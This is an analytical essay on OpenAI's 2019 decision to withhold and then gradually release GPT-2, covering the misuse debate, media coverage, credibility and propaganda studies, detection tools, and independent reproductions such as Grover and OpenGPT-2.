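Evidence of actual misuse was scarce. OpenAI had adapted GPT-2 to write Amazon reviews with a chosen star rating, which suggested that somebody could use it to write fake ones. Clark later conceded that he and his colleagues had not done enough experiments to justify each risk they listed. For instance, they had warned about impersonation without testing whether GPT-2 could impersonate anyone.

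In February, OpenAI had not committed to releasing the larger models at all, although people often describe this announcement as the start of a staged release. That term first appeared in May, in an update to the post, when OpenAI released the second model. In November, Solaiman and colleagues made the plan sound more settled than it had been, writing that OpenAI had chosen a staged release process and had released the smallest model in February as its first step.

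### The connection with the 2018 report

Three of the seven people who signed the announcement, Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, had also co-written *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* a year earlier. Brundage, the report's lead author, had since moved from Oxford to OpenAI's policy team, and Howard wrote that he was heavily involved in the decision. Amodei, now OpenAI's research director, was the only one of the three who also co-wrote the technical paper. OpenAI thanked two more of the report's authors, Allan Dafoe and Rebecca Crootof, for comments on a draft of the announcement. Another, Jacob Steinhardt, had given feedback on the technical paper.

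Automated phishing and propaganda, which the report had warned about, also appear in OpenAI's list of misuses. Brundage told 80,000 Hours on the day of the announcement that GPT-2 was impressive partly because it wrote faster and in greater quantities than any person could. In the report's terms, this made it efficient and scalable. GPT-2 also gave OpenAI an opportunity to act on publication norms. One of the report's authors at OpenAI later told Shevlane that "talk is cheap" on such norms and that it was harder to do something about them.

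OpenAI took up some of the report's suggestions on openness and left others alone:

| Suggestion in the 2018 report | What OpenAI did in February 2019 |
|---|---|
| Assess the risks before publishing | Staff tried out the model and discussed it informally |
| Choose a point between full openness and secrecy | Published a paper, a small model and some code |
| Explain any restriction in public | Gave its reasons in the announcement and in interviews |
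| Keep the model and let people use it remotely | Did not offer this to the public |
| Share the model within a trusted group | Did not announce this until May |

Brundage told 80,000 Hours that researchers had withheld models and code before. He thought OpenAI's decision was new because it was explicitly based on the risk of misuse and OpenAI had said so openly to start a debate. OpenAI gave its reasons publicly, as the report had urged, but this fell short of the risk assessment the report had proposed, since OpenAI published no estimate of how likely any of the four misuses was or how much harm it might do. A critic had complained that the report itself lacked such estimates.

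Offering remote access to GPT-2, or sharing it only with a trusted group, would have suited the model fairly well. Either would have let outside researchers test the large model and look for ways to detect its output, without giving everyone a copy. OpenAI mentioned neither option in February. Both would have taken some work to set up, and OpenAI's later agreements with research partners required "extensive negotiation", according to Solaiman and colleagues.

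### "Too dangerous to release"

According to The Next Web, OpenAI emailed selected reporters about GPT-2 before the announcement, after they had agreed to publish nothing until a set time. Such embargoes are normal for technology news, and this one explains why so many articles appeared on 14 February. OpenAI also gave several publications, including The Verge, temporary access to the model. Matt Gardner, who worked on language processing, complained on Twitter that journalists had seen the large model while no researcher he knew of had.

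Clark told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI's approach was like building a lawn mower that sometimes dripped a little oil on the grass and then making the leak the main point of the publicity, which most manufacturers would not do. He believed journalists thought the risks of AI received too little coverage, and he hoped that giving them a way to write about the subject would lead to a better discussion.

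The coverage focused on the danger. *Wired* called its article "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public", and a columnist in the *Guardian* told readers to brace for "the robot apocalypse", according to a critical blog post that Zeus News republished. On 15 February the *Independent* attributed the judgement to OpenAI in an article headlined "AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators" (Cockburn, 2019). The article's first sentence repeated the headline's claim, but the second reported only that OpenAI was worried about misuse.

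OpenAI's announcement refers to "concerns about malicious applications" and does not use the word "dangerous". The famous description of GPT-2 as dangerous therefore seems to have come from headline writers who strengthened OpenAI's wording. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell later quoted a version of it as an example of an "overwrought headline" and contrasted it with what OpenAI had written. The headlines presented as fact a danger that OpenAI had said it was unsure about.

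OpenAI still bears some responsibility for the confusion. As The Next Web pointed out, OpenAI's email to reporters combined a story about a new model with one about the ethics of releasing models in general, and a reporter in a hurry could easily conclude that the second story was about the dangers of this model. OpenAI's representatives said afterwards that they had not known GPT-2 to be dangerous but could not be certain it was safe, and that they were more concerned about text generators in general.

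## The dispute over withholding GPT-2

Many machine-learning researchers criticised OpenAI for withholding GPT-2, while people who worked on AI policy mostly approved. CSET, a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University, described this split in looking back on 2019. The policy specialists were glad that someone had started work on publication norms, even if GPT-2 itself was not especially risky. The two sides were therefore often arguing about different things, because the critics were judging the risk of GPT-2 and OpenAI's defenders were thinking about later models.

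The argument started on Twitter and moved to blogs within days. The following week, OpenAI staff debated some of their most outspoken critics on a live-streamed panel, TWIML's *Dissecting the Controversy around OpenAI's New Language Model* (2019).

### An ordinary advance

Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning academic, criticized the decision in a blog post that Zeus News republished. He thought GPT-2 was good work, but that any of dozens of laboratories might have produced something similar within a month or two. He could not see what OpenAI achieved by withholding something so close to everyone else's research. Another researcher made the same point jokingly in a tweet that Shevlane quotes, writing "So it's dangerous now" after noting that GPT-2's perplexity on a test made of Wikipedia articles was 0.8 lower than the previous record.

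Perplexity measures how unsure a model is about the next word. It equals e^L, where L is the average penalty per word, so a model with a perplexity of 18 is about as unsure as someone guessing among 18 equally likely words. Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, defended OpenAI in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, and gave the scores for two tests:

| Test | Best earlier perplexity | GPT-2 |
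|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 (Wikipedia articles) | 18.3 | 17.5 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a long passage) | 99 | 8.6 |

The joke was about the Wikipedia test, where GPT-2 only slightly beat the earlier record. But that record belonged to a version of Google's Transformer-XL trained specially on Wikipedia articles, and GPT-2 had no such training. The improvement on LAMBADA was very large, although it may look larger than it was because nobody had published a LAMBADA perplexity for Transformer-XL.

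Ryan Lowe, a doctoral student at McGill University and a former OpenAI intern, agreed that OpenAI had only scaled up existing methods. But in *OpenAI's GPT-2*, he recalled searching the output of his own dialogue models in late 2016 for a single plausible sentence. He doubted that a colleague who saw the unicorn story the day before the announcement would have believed a machine wrote it.

Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, judged in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* that none of the samples was good enough for direct misuse, and pointed to the contradiction about the unicorns' horns. He later added a correction after Alec Radford, the technical paper's first author, told him that he had linked to the wrong page of unselected samples and that the right ones were much closer in quality to the ones OpenAI had showcased.

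Based on the evidence available in February 2019, GPT-2 used an ordinary method but was unusually good at writing long passages. An ordinary model can also do harm. Lipton himself had considered machine-written text a risk to society since 2015, when he trained neural networks to write fake product reviews in the style of particular reviewers.

### The charge of publicity

François Chollet, creator of the programming library Keras, was among those who called the decision a publicity stunt, according to VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society*. Lipton thought the concern might be genuine, but he also saw a habit of seeking publicity, since OpenAI had once got into the *New York Times* with the unsurprising finding that a program with the wrong objective learns the wrong behaviour.

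Lowe admitted OpenAI had reasons to want attention. It had invited coverage by letting journalists use the model, and a higher profile could bring a non-profit more donations. He believed the staff were sincere because he knew many of them, but he acknowledged that outsiders had to take this on trust.

Shevlane argues that suspicion was likely whatever OpenAI's motives. A laboratory can hardly call its model dangerous without implying that the model does something new, and researchers compete for credit for new work. Many university researchers already felt that company laboratories marketed their papers better and received more than their share of citations, so OpenAI's warning sounded to them like a boast.

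In February, nobody outside OpenAI could determine its motive. The press embargo was consistent with both a publicity campaign and a sincere attempt to start a public debate. The motive matters less than the critics implied, since a laboratory that wants publicity can still be right about a risk. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* suggested the headline "OpenAI improves machine learning model for text generator". That would have been accurate, but it would have left out that the program wrote well enough to worry its makers.

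### Reproducibility and rich laboratories

Anima Anandkumar, a professor at Caltech and a research director at the chip maker Nvidia, was the most prominent critic to defend open research. Speaking for herself, she told The Verge that OpenAI had "put academics at a big disadvantage" (article reposted by JL (2019) in *AI researchers debate ethics of sharing*). During the panel discussion, she said the policy would hurt students and researchers in marginalised communities, who have the least access to computing power, and would do little to stop malicious people from copying the model.

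Zhang added that researchers need open code to check surprising results. He did not doubt OpenAI's figures, because its earlier open work had earned his trust, but he expected less honest groups to benefit if secrecy became normal. The EFF pointed to BERT, a language model that Google had published in full less than six months earlier and had already led to much new research. It feared that companies with commercial reasons for secrecy would take OpenAI's decision as permission to publish less.

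Lowe defended OpenAI, noting that it had published code, hundreds of unselected samples and the number of attempts each showcase text took. He thought this met the usual standard for papers in the field. This only partly answered the criticism, because outsiders could test the small model but could not confirm the large one's scores without spending tens of thousands of dollars. Miles Brundage told The Verge that OpenAI was "acutely aware" of the problem and might invite more people to test the model.

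This was the critics' best-supported objection at the time, because withholding the model was already hindering researchers, while its misuse was still a guess. But OpenAI could have addressed much of the objection without publishing the weights. The EFF asked it to give the full model to academics at least, and even Zelikman, who opposed a public release, wanted to share it with some non-profit institutions under contract.

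Anandkumar's comparison between students and malicious groups is harder to answer. The cost of training a copy excluded people who couldn't afford it, whatever their intentions. Withholding GPT-2 therefore made most sense if the main danger came from people with little money, but Zelikman conceded that some who would gain most from such a model could afford to build their own.

### Cheap propaganda

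Delip Rao, who had worked on using AI to detect misinformation, thought OpenAI exaggerated the threat because a lack of good writing rarely held propagandists back. He told The Verge that they produced much of their fake news by copying and pasting pieces of other stories. He said fluent text would not help spammers much either, since most spam filters also consider information such as a user's internet address and recent activity. Rao also said OpenAI had not spent enough time proving that GPT-2 was dangerous. The EFF likewise complained that OpenAI had published a bullet-point list of risks without anything resembling a rigorous assessment.

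Zelikman was more worried about astroturfing, which means faking public support. When the American communications regulator was deciding whether to drop its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some websites over others, it received many fake comments in favour of dropping them. The comments were recognisable as fake because their format was nearly identical. Writing varied comments by hand is slow and expensive, but GPT-2 might produce them quickly and cheaply. Lowe added that these campaigns work because people are influenced by how many others seem to share a view, even when the view makes little sense.

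Rao and Zelikman were partly talking about different kinds of text. One fake article can reach a million readers, so a propagandist can reasonably spend an hour writing it and gains little from using a machine. A machine helps more with fake comments, because a thousand of them require a thousand different texts.

How much money GPT-2 saves a propagandist on comments depends on how much checking they need. Suppose a commenter earns $10 an hour and writes 20 comments an hour, so each comment costs 50 cents. If the same person instead reads 120 GPT-2 comments an hour and keeps half, each usable comment costs about 17 cents. That saving would be useful but would not transform the business. The cost falls almost to zero only if nobody has to read the comments before posting them.

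OpenAI had published no estimates of this kind. Brundage told The Verge that OpenAI had consulted outside experts and had meant to warn about increasingly capable text generators as well as GPT-2. He conceded that it "should have been more precise on that distinction". The critics were right that OpenAI had not demonstrated a concrete threat, but they had not shown that there was none. Researchers could test much of what was in dispute by asking readers to compare GPT-2's articles with real ones, measuring how much editing its output needed, and watching whether propagandists began using the small model that OpenAI had released.

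### How soon others would copy GPT-2

Almost everyone expected somebody to reproduce GPT-2 within months. An assistant professor at New York University, whom Shevlane quotes, thought that one person with enough computing power could do it in a month or two. Howard's estimate was slightly longer. He also said that someone could do it more cheaply but more slowly, by buying eight graphics processors and a machine to hold them for about $20,000 and training the model for ten months.

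The two sides mostly disagreed about whether a few months' delay was worthwhile. Anandkumar thought it was not, because so much was already public, including OpenAI's own paper. A professor at an American university tweeted that Pandora's box was open and that people would have to learn to live with AI's "fake reality".

A copy of GPT-2 would undermine OpenAI's policy only if its makers also published the weights. Shevlane explains that it was hard to get everyone to hold back because hundreds of separate organisations publish AI research, universities have little power to stop their staff from publishing, and researchers build their careers on new papers. A doctoral student in Canada later told him that there was little point in giving up potentially harmful research, because someone else would do it. This may be true of any single researcher, partly because so many others reason the same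 way.

High training costs also gave OpenAI a reason to keep the weights. Adapting a finished model costs far less than training one, so a laboratory that uploads its model gives away its best chance to influence how people use it. A member of OpenAI's policy team, whom Shevlane calls "Robin", made this argument to him. It requires that few equivalent models be available for download, but not that the model stay secret forever. OpenAI could find out how soon an equivalent would appear by waiting.

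### What defenders needed

Howard declined to say whether OpenAI should release GPT-2, but he thought that withholding it would weaken the defence against disinformation. He considered the most likely attack to be a foreign government spending about $100,000 to expand its existing campaigns. He could see only one practical defence, which was to use the same tools to identify and counter disinformation. He expected a large community to do this better than a few organisations could, and gave Wikipedia as an example of what many volunteers can build. He also doubted that people could make informed decisions about a technology they had never been able to try.

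Researchers had a technical reason to want the model as well as samples of its writing. OpenAI's top-k sampling never picks an unlikely word, which makes the text unnaturally predictable, and a detector can learn to recognize this. But a propagandist could use a different sampling method, so researchers who had only OpenAI's samples might build a detector that worked on those samples and failed on real propaganda. Lowe expected detection to be difficult in any case, especially for short texts.

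Howard and the EFF assumed that access to the model would help defenders more than attackers. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argued that publishing software flaws often favours defenders, but that nobody should assume the same of AI research. The balance depends on whether an adequate defence is possible and whether attackers would make the same discovery independently.

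Shevlane tested this reasoning on Rowan Zellers, who led the work on Grover, a similar model from May 2019. He asked Zellers to imagine giving the public 1,000 machine guns and 1,000 bulletproof vests. Zellers agreed this would be a bad idea, but thought researchers should still be able to take the guns apart and look for better defences. Shevlane was sceptical, because a machine gun does not necessarily contain any clue about how to stop bullets.

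Sharing GPT-2 with selected researchers would have addressed much of the EFF's objection, but it would not have satisfied Howard, who wanted the people affected by disinformation to have the tools too. OpenAI could fairly easily test the narrower claim that researchers with access to the model could build better detectors than researchers without it.

### False alarms

Some researchers feared that exaggerated warnings would reduce the public's trust. If GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, people might ignore a later warning about a dangerous system. In a tweet that Shevlane quotes, one of them compared overstating what AI can do to running up credit card debt that the industry would eventually have to repay. The EFF said that OpenAI had considered the risks of releasing the model but not the risks of hinting at danger without a detailed analysis.

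Researchers also worried that AI could lose funding if it disappointed people who expected too much, a pattern known as an "AI winter". Shevlane found that most AI researchers preferred to play down the pace of progress in public, so OpenAI broke with an informal policy on public relations as well as on publishing.

OpenAI had called its decision an experiment and said it might be wrong. Such an experiment need not make people distrust later warnings, provided they know it is an experiment. But people who read only that the model was "too dangerous to release" had no way of knowing this. Brundage said that OpenAI had told journalists that GPT-2 sometimes broke down and had hoped they would report the failures they found, but that they had done so less than he expected.

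In early 2019 the objection was a prediction about how the public would respond to a future warning, and neither side had much evidence. Nobody could test the prediction until there was another warning and the public either heeded or ignored it. Staying silent about a danger or playing it down also carries a risk, because researchers will lose trust if the danger turns out to be real.

### Time to prepare

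Howard made the best case for a delay. He did not want "zero-day" threats to become acceptable in AI. In computer security, a zero-day attack exploits a flaw before anyone has had time to prepare. He and others had warned about language models before, but few people took the danger seriously until OpenAI showed what such a model could do. Zelikman hoped lawmakers would use the time to write rules for text generators.

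A delay also left OpenAI free to release GPT-2 later, whereas a release would be irreversible. Jack Clark compared the model to the software behind deepfakes, which programmers had released freely and other people had soon misused.

Rebecca Crootof, who co-wrote the 2018 report, saw a limit to this argument. In *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019), she agreed that nobody can undo a release or foresee every misuse. But she argued that the same is true of almost any new technology, so a laboratory that always followed this reasoning would hold back a lot of useful work.

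Zhang thought publicity would protect people better than delay. He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. Knowing about nuclear weapons protects nobody from fallout, but people who know about photo editing are harder to fool with a fake picture. He would have accepted a short delay for a particularly dangerous deceptive technology if OpenAI committed to a release date.

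Zelikman replied that people rely on language far more than on pictures to tell each other things, and that every way of living with unlimited fake text had a cost:

- Websites could verify who their users were, but this would end anonymity, and only about 0.1% of Twitter accounts were verified at the time.
- People could listen only to those they already trusted, but this would create echo chambers.
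- People could write longer and more complicated posts, but few would want to, and better models would probably learn to imitate them.

Zhang's comparison also works better for some fakes than for others. One of his examples was a picture of Vladimir Putin riding a bear, which is absurd enough to make people suspicious. But a fake comment about a tax bill looks like any other comment, so knowing that fakes exist does not help a reader pick it out. OpenAI could also make the public aware of text generators without releasing the weights, as its announcement had just done.

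The value of a delay depends on what people do with it, and OpenAI's plan for using it was weak. OpenAI had not said what would have to happen before it released the full model. The EFF argued that no period of secrecy would reduce the danger, since powerful institutions would soon have their own copies. That seems too strong, because even a few months could help a website improve its checks on new accounts. But OpenAI was not ready to use the time well. "Cameron", the senior employee whom Shevlane interviewed, recalled that in April a colleague alarmed him by pointing out that they were "nowhere near" having enough research to make good decisions.

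### Review in other fields

OpenAI defended its decision partly by pointing to biotechnology and cybersecurity, where researchers had long debated what to publish. The EFF rejected the comparison with responsible disclosure, because GPT-2 had no flaw to repair and OpenAI had set no date for publishing. The EFF was right that the term did not fit, but AI researchers might still learn from biology, where researchers have had to consider restricting dangerous results that nobody could repair.

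Crootof thought AI researchers could borrow norms from several fields, including nuclear research, the life sciences and cryptography. She proposed that they consider, among other things, who might suffer harm, how likely and lasting it would be, whether it would be reversible, and what benefits people would lose if the work stayed secret. OpenAI's announcement had described possible harms and benefits but had not tried to weigh one against the other.

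Crootof also discussed the risk that a company may cite security to justify secrecy that serves its own interests. She called this the pretext problem, and the 2018 report had raised it too. She suggested that a laboratory could withhold a model but still disclose what it can do and the reason for withholding it. Outsiders could then judge that reason and criticise it if it was poor. This is roughly what happened to OpenAI, although critics who could not use the large model had to rely on OpenAI's account of it.

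The precedents are better evidence for having some kind of review than for the kind OpenAI carried out. A government advisory board assessed the bird flu research, whereas OpenAI assessed its own model, with comments from outsiders it chose. The EFF doubted that any single organisation could judge its own research objectively, and wanted laboratories to consult a wider group of experts before making such decisions. Crootof left open whether the researchers, their institution, an independent board or a government should do the reviewing, and thought different harms might call for different reviewers. According to Lowe, some company laboratories already had teams that reviewed research for fairness before release, but the rest of the field did not know what standards they applied.

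### Practice for later models

OpenAI's supporters mainly argued that researchers should practise being careful before a mistake could do serious damage. Zelikman called GPT-2 a "good toy example" for this purpose. Lowe pointed out that programs were already helping to decide who got a loan or a job and how long convicted people spent in prison, and that researchers had found biases in them only after years of use. He wanted a workshop at a major conference to discuss norms, and a safety checklist for researchers to complete before publishing. He was also disappointed by the sarcasm of some famous researchers, because it might teach students that the social effects of their work did not matter.

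One critic on Twitter had praised DeepMind for releasing WaveNet, a model that produced realistic speech, without any such fuss. Lowe disagreed, because DeepMind's first announcement of WaveNet had not mentioned ethics at all. He thought OpenAI deserved some credit for raising the subject, even if it mainly wanted attention.

Lipton agreed that the public should discuss the risks of machine learning, but thought that "a PR stunt is the wrong vehicle". Zhang and the EFF feared that other laboratories would learn the wrong lesson and publish less.

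The argument from practice would justify withholding even a harmless model, so no discovery about GPT-2 could refute it. It should therefore be judged by whether the practice was good. In February, OpenAI practised making the decision largely by itself, without published criteria, and explaining its reasons publicly. Of these habits, only public explanation was clearly worth spreading, and it remained to be seen whether other laboratories would copy it.

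People who worried about long-term AI risk were particularly interested in such habits. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had gone further than OpenAI in November 2018, when it decided to keep its research private unless it explicitly decided to publish. Buck Shlegeris, who worked there, later discussed GPT-2 with Connor Leahy, a student who had tried to reproduce the model and planned to publish his copy. Leahy still disagreed with much of OpenAI's reasoning about GPT-2 after their conversation, but in June 2019 he decided to keep his copy private because he thought someone would eventually build something truly dangerous and researchers needed shared safety norms before then.

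*The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many people concerned about advanced AI write, welcomed this decision as a way to avoid the "unilateralist's curse". Bostrom and two colleagues had used this term for situations in which several people can each take a risky step alone, so the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. If ten laboratories could each release a dangerous model, and each independently had a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one would release it would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A norm of respecting other people's safety concerns would lower that chance, but it would also let one overcautious laboratory hold up everyone else.

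One LessWrong commenter called Leahy's decision purely symbolic, since his copy was much weaker than the original, and asked whether only well-funded organisations should have the best models. Other users were more interested in what GPT-2 meant for more general AI than in misuse. In the comments on *Two Small Experiments on GPT-2*, one person argued that the model was either neutral or good news, because it might help researchers work out how to make advanced AI safe if they could improve it enormously, and would not matter much for general AI if they could not. This argument leaves out the possibility that a greatly improved GPT-2 would itself be dangerous, which was the main reason OpenAI's supporters gave for starting to practise in 2019.

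## What the nine-month staged release tested and found

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four stages between February and November 2019, with each model two or three times as large as the one before. Between stages, it studied the larger models, partly with outside researchers. The tests answered some of critics' questions from February, particularly how convincing readers found the text and how well software could recognise it. They were less useful for learning whether anyone would misuse the model.

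### The four releases

OpenAI described staged release as publishing a family of models gradually, so that people have time to study each one and discuss its effects. Solaiman and colleagues list the steps in an appendix to their report:

| 2019 | Parameters | Released with it | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Technical paper and code for generating text | OpenAI feared misuse of the larger versions |
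| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes and a simple detector | OpenAI judged the risk well below that of the largest model, and thought many others could already train an equivalent |
| August | 774 million | First version of the report and a contract for sharing models | OpenAI had found good uses of the smaller models and no misuse |
| November | 1.5 billion | A better detector and an updated report | Readers found the text only slightly more credible than the 774-million model's, and OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse |

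The May update lists the factors OpenAI had considered, including how easily people could get coherent text from each size of the model and how soon others might publish a copy. OpenAI admitted it was still unsure about some of these factors. It gave them no weights or thresholds, so an outsider could not have worked out from the list what result would stop the next release.

The August decision also seems at odds with the evidence published with it. In the post releasing a model twice the size of the last, OpenAI wrote that new research on how convincing synthetic text could be had made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models". Its observations of how people used GPT-2 were more reassuring. According to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), OpenAI had found no attempts at misuse and had seen people use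 the model to complete computer code, help with grammar and develop systems for answering medical questions.

By November, other organisations had published larger language models. *GPT-2 1.5B release* says OpenAI kept to its plan anyway, to give other developers an example of a complete staged release. "Cameron", the senior employee, admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision.

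OpenAI gave four research groups access to the larger models before releasing them publicly. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the text, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might use the models, the University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how detectable the text remained after fine-tuning (further training on chosen data). OpenAI had to approve each project, and its contract barred the groups from sharing the models or using them for anything else.

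OpenAI chose partners with expertise it thought it lacked. "Robin", a member of its policy team, told Shevlane that AI researchers could help a lot with detection but had no idea how somebody might use a model to topple a government in East Africa, so OpenAI was also talking to disinformation specialists.

### How credible readers found the text

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell first used the version of GPT-2 that anyone could download to write news stories about the seizure of a North Korean ship, a subject on which a foreign government might want to influence Americans. They described the work in a *Foreign Affairs* article, which Al Majalla reprinted as *Not Your Father’s Bots*. In one group of readers, 72% judged the GPT-2 stories credible, compared with 83% for genuine *New York Times* articles.

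A person had picked the GPT-2 samples. Kreps and McCain wanted to imitate a real disinformation team, in which a human writes the opening, including the false claim, and the model writes the rest. The body only has to sound relevant and trustworthy enough for the reader to accept the opening.

This is a reasonable test of what a propagandist with GPT-2 could achieve, but it is a poor measure of how much work the model saves. Suppose one in twenty outputs from a weak model is good enough to publish, and one in two from a strong model. An editor who keeps generating stories until one is good enough will show readers equally good stories from both. The editor will need more time with the weak model, but a survey of readers cannot measure that.

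Comparisons between sizes had the same problem at first. With hand-picked samples, about 66% of readers found the 355-million model's stories credible, and about 75% found the larger models' stories credible. For a follow-up, which Solaiman and colleagues include as an appendix, the Cornell researchers automated the process so that nobody chose the best outputs. Readers gave the text a credibility score out of 10:

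| Parameters | Average score | Gain over the previous size |
|---|---|---|
| 355 million | 6.07 | – |
| 774 million | 6.72 | 0.65 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.91 | 0.19 |

OpenAI said the small final gain made it more inclined to release the largest model. This reasoning is sound within limits, because a propagandist who already had the 774-million-parameter model would gain little from the next one. But it compares each model only with the one before. A laboratory that always did this could release a long series of models, each slightly more convincing than the last, and eventually release one it would have refused to release directly after the first.

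Kreps and her colleagues later published three experiments in *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (2020). People largely could not tell GPT-2's text from a human's, and their party loyalties affected which stories they believed. But reading the stories did little to change their views on policy. Some generated stories contained mistakes an informed reader should have caught, such as the claim that "DPRK", the abbreviation for North Korea's official name, was the initials of Kim Jong Un's father.

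The result supports those who had doubted in February that propagandists were held back by a lack of fluent text. It is weaker evidence about long campaigns, in which people see the same claim many times from what appear to be many sources.

### Propaganda from fine-tuned models

GPT-2 was trained on millions of web pages about many subjects, so an extremist could not rely on it to keep to one ideology without fine-tuning it. Researchers at Middlebury's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism fine-tuned copies of GPT-2 on writing from four ideologies: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. The resulting models could produce propaganda for each.

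The study shows that fine-tuning for this purpose works. It does not establish whether the propaganda would recruit anyone, or whether an extremist group would want a machine to write it when committed members will already do so for free.

The researchers also tried existing detection software on the output. It did badly at identifying individual texts, but they thought it could still give an expert reasonable grounds to suspect that somebody was using a text generator. Both can be true because flags add up across an account's posts. Suppose a detector catches only 30% of synthetic posts and wrongly flags 2% of human ones. It would flag about 60 posts from an account with 200 synthetic posts, and about four from a person who had written 200.

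The Middlebury work also shows a limit of staged release as a way of finding dangers early. The harm to victims depends on how an attacker has adapted the model, but a laboratory can test only the adaptations that it or its partners think of.

### Detecting machine-written text

OpenAI's first detector, from May, was a simple one that used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to estimate from a text's words and word pairs whether GPT-2 had written it. Solaiman and colleagues report that when the models drew on their whole vocabulary, the detector was right 88% of the time for the smallest model and 74% for the largest. Accuracy was higher for top-k sampling, which leaves out unlikely tokens. With k set to 40, it was 97% for the smallest model and 93% for the largest. A propagandist could therefore make detection considerably harder by sampling from the whole vocabulary instead.

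The November detector was more powerful. OpenAI fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model from Facebook, to tell the largest GPT-2's output from the web pages in GPT-2's training collection. It classified about 95% of the texts correctly.

OpenAI found that text from larger models was harder to classify, but that detectors trained on such text were more accurate and more robust. Training on a mixture of sampling methods also helped. These results partly support the researchers who said in February that defenders needed the large model. But much of the benefit came from having the model's output, and in May OpenAI had published some 250,000 samples for each combination of model and sampling method without releasing the weights. Anyone who wanted to try other sampling methods or study how fine-tuning affected detection still needed the weights.

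As OpenAI acknowledged, publishing a detector can also help propagandists evade it, since they can run every draft through it and post only the ones that pass.

An accuracy of 95% also sounds better than it is. Suppose a website receives 10,000 posts, of which 1 in 100 is synthetic, and the detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds. It flags 95 of the 100 synthetic posts. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 human posts, which is 495. More than four-fifths of the people it accuses have done nothing wrong. In August OpenAI estimated that a working system would probably need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%, and the same calculation shows why:

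| Accuracy on both kinds | Synthetic posts flagged | Human posts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 99.9% | About 100 | About 10 | 91% |
| 99.99% | About 100 | About 1 | 99% |

The detector would be more useful where synthetic text was common. If half of the posts were synthetic, 95% of its flags would be correct. A moderator could also use it to choose which accounts to review, because a false alarm would then take a few minutes to check and wouldn't remove anyone's account.

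People also needed help spotting synthetic text, so researchers at Harvard and a joint MIT and IBM laboratory built a tool called GLTR. It colours each word according to how likely a language model rates it, so that readers can see when a text is unusually predictable. GLTR raised readers' accuracy at spotting synthetic text from 54%, barely better than guessing, to 72%. But it relies on the same predictability as the simple detector, and changing the sampling method can remove that.

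OpenAI concluded that a detector that used only the text would not be enough, and that websites should combine it with human judgement, public education and metadata, such as the time and location of a post. Delip Rao had said much the same about spam filters in February.

### The copies

While OpenAI was running its tests, other people were building their own versions. Rowan Zellers and his colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, had asked for access to GPT-2 to study machine-written disinformation. Zellers told Shevlane that OpenAI offered them only the second- or third-largest model, through a demonstration page that didn't let them change the sampling method. An adversary would certainly change that setting, and they wanted to find out what an adversary might do. So they built Grover, one of the earliest of these versions,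 in less than two months and published a paper on it in late May.

Grover was trained on news articles along with their headlines and web addresses. A user could therefore ask for a story with a particular headline in the style of a particular site, which made Grover easier to steer than GPT-2. Readers rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by people. Zellers and his colleagues also turned Grover into a detector, which recognised Grover's articles with about 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best other detector they tried.

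Zellers believed that this detector was a good enough defence for the time being, but he held back the largest Grover model because he had met researchers who thought such models dangerous. He published the code for training it and sent the weights to researchers who emailed him. He checked them by searching for their names on Google, and said that an educational email address perhaps helped. A patient impostor could probably have passed this check. In September the team released the largest model to everyone, on the grounds that other large language models were already public.

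Connor Leahy, the student in Germany who decided in June to keep his copy of GPT-2 private, had built it in about 200 hours during a university vacation. He had never worked with this type of model. Google gave him free computing power that he valued at about $43,000. Before he changed his mind, he had a call with Jack Clark, who told him more about possible misuse than OpenAI had published, including examples from Russia's disinformation campaign during its annexation of Crimea. The call moved him, but he was persuaded by the argument about norms for later systems.

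His copy turned out to be poor. In an *Addendum* to his announcement, Leahy compared its perplexity with GPT-2's (lower is better):

| Test | GPT-2 | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 (Wikipedia articles) | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a long passage) | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| Penn Treebank (mostly newspaper text) | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy doubted that his model was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2. He had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI, so the problem was in the details of the training. That suggests copying GPT-2 was harder than people on both sides had assumed in February, but perhaps not by much. Zellers thought that Leahy had got nearly everything right and that another month and more text would have given far better results.

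On 20 August, OpenAI wrote that nobody had yet publicly released a model the size of the full GPT-2. The first public copy of comparable quality appeared two days later. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modelling, adapted Grover's code and collected their own web pages from links on Reddit. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, puts the cost of training the model at about $50,000 of rented computing, the figure that Jeremy Howard had estimated in February. On most tests, the model's perplexity was slightly worse than that of the largest GPT-2 but better than that of the 774-million model.

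The $50,000 covers one successful training run. The students had used about $500,000 worth of computing, which Google again provided for free, to train ten models, and the first was the best. Gokaslan later told Shevlane that a patient person could have trained the model for less than $10,000 by letting the training run for more than a month.

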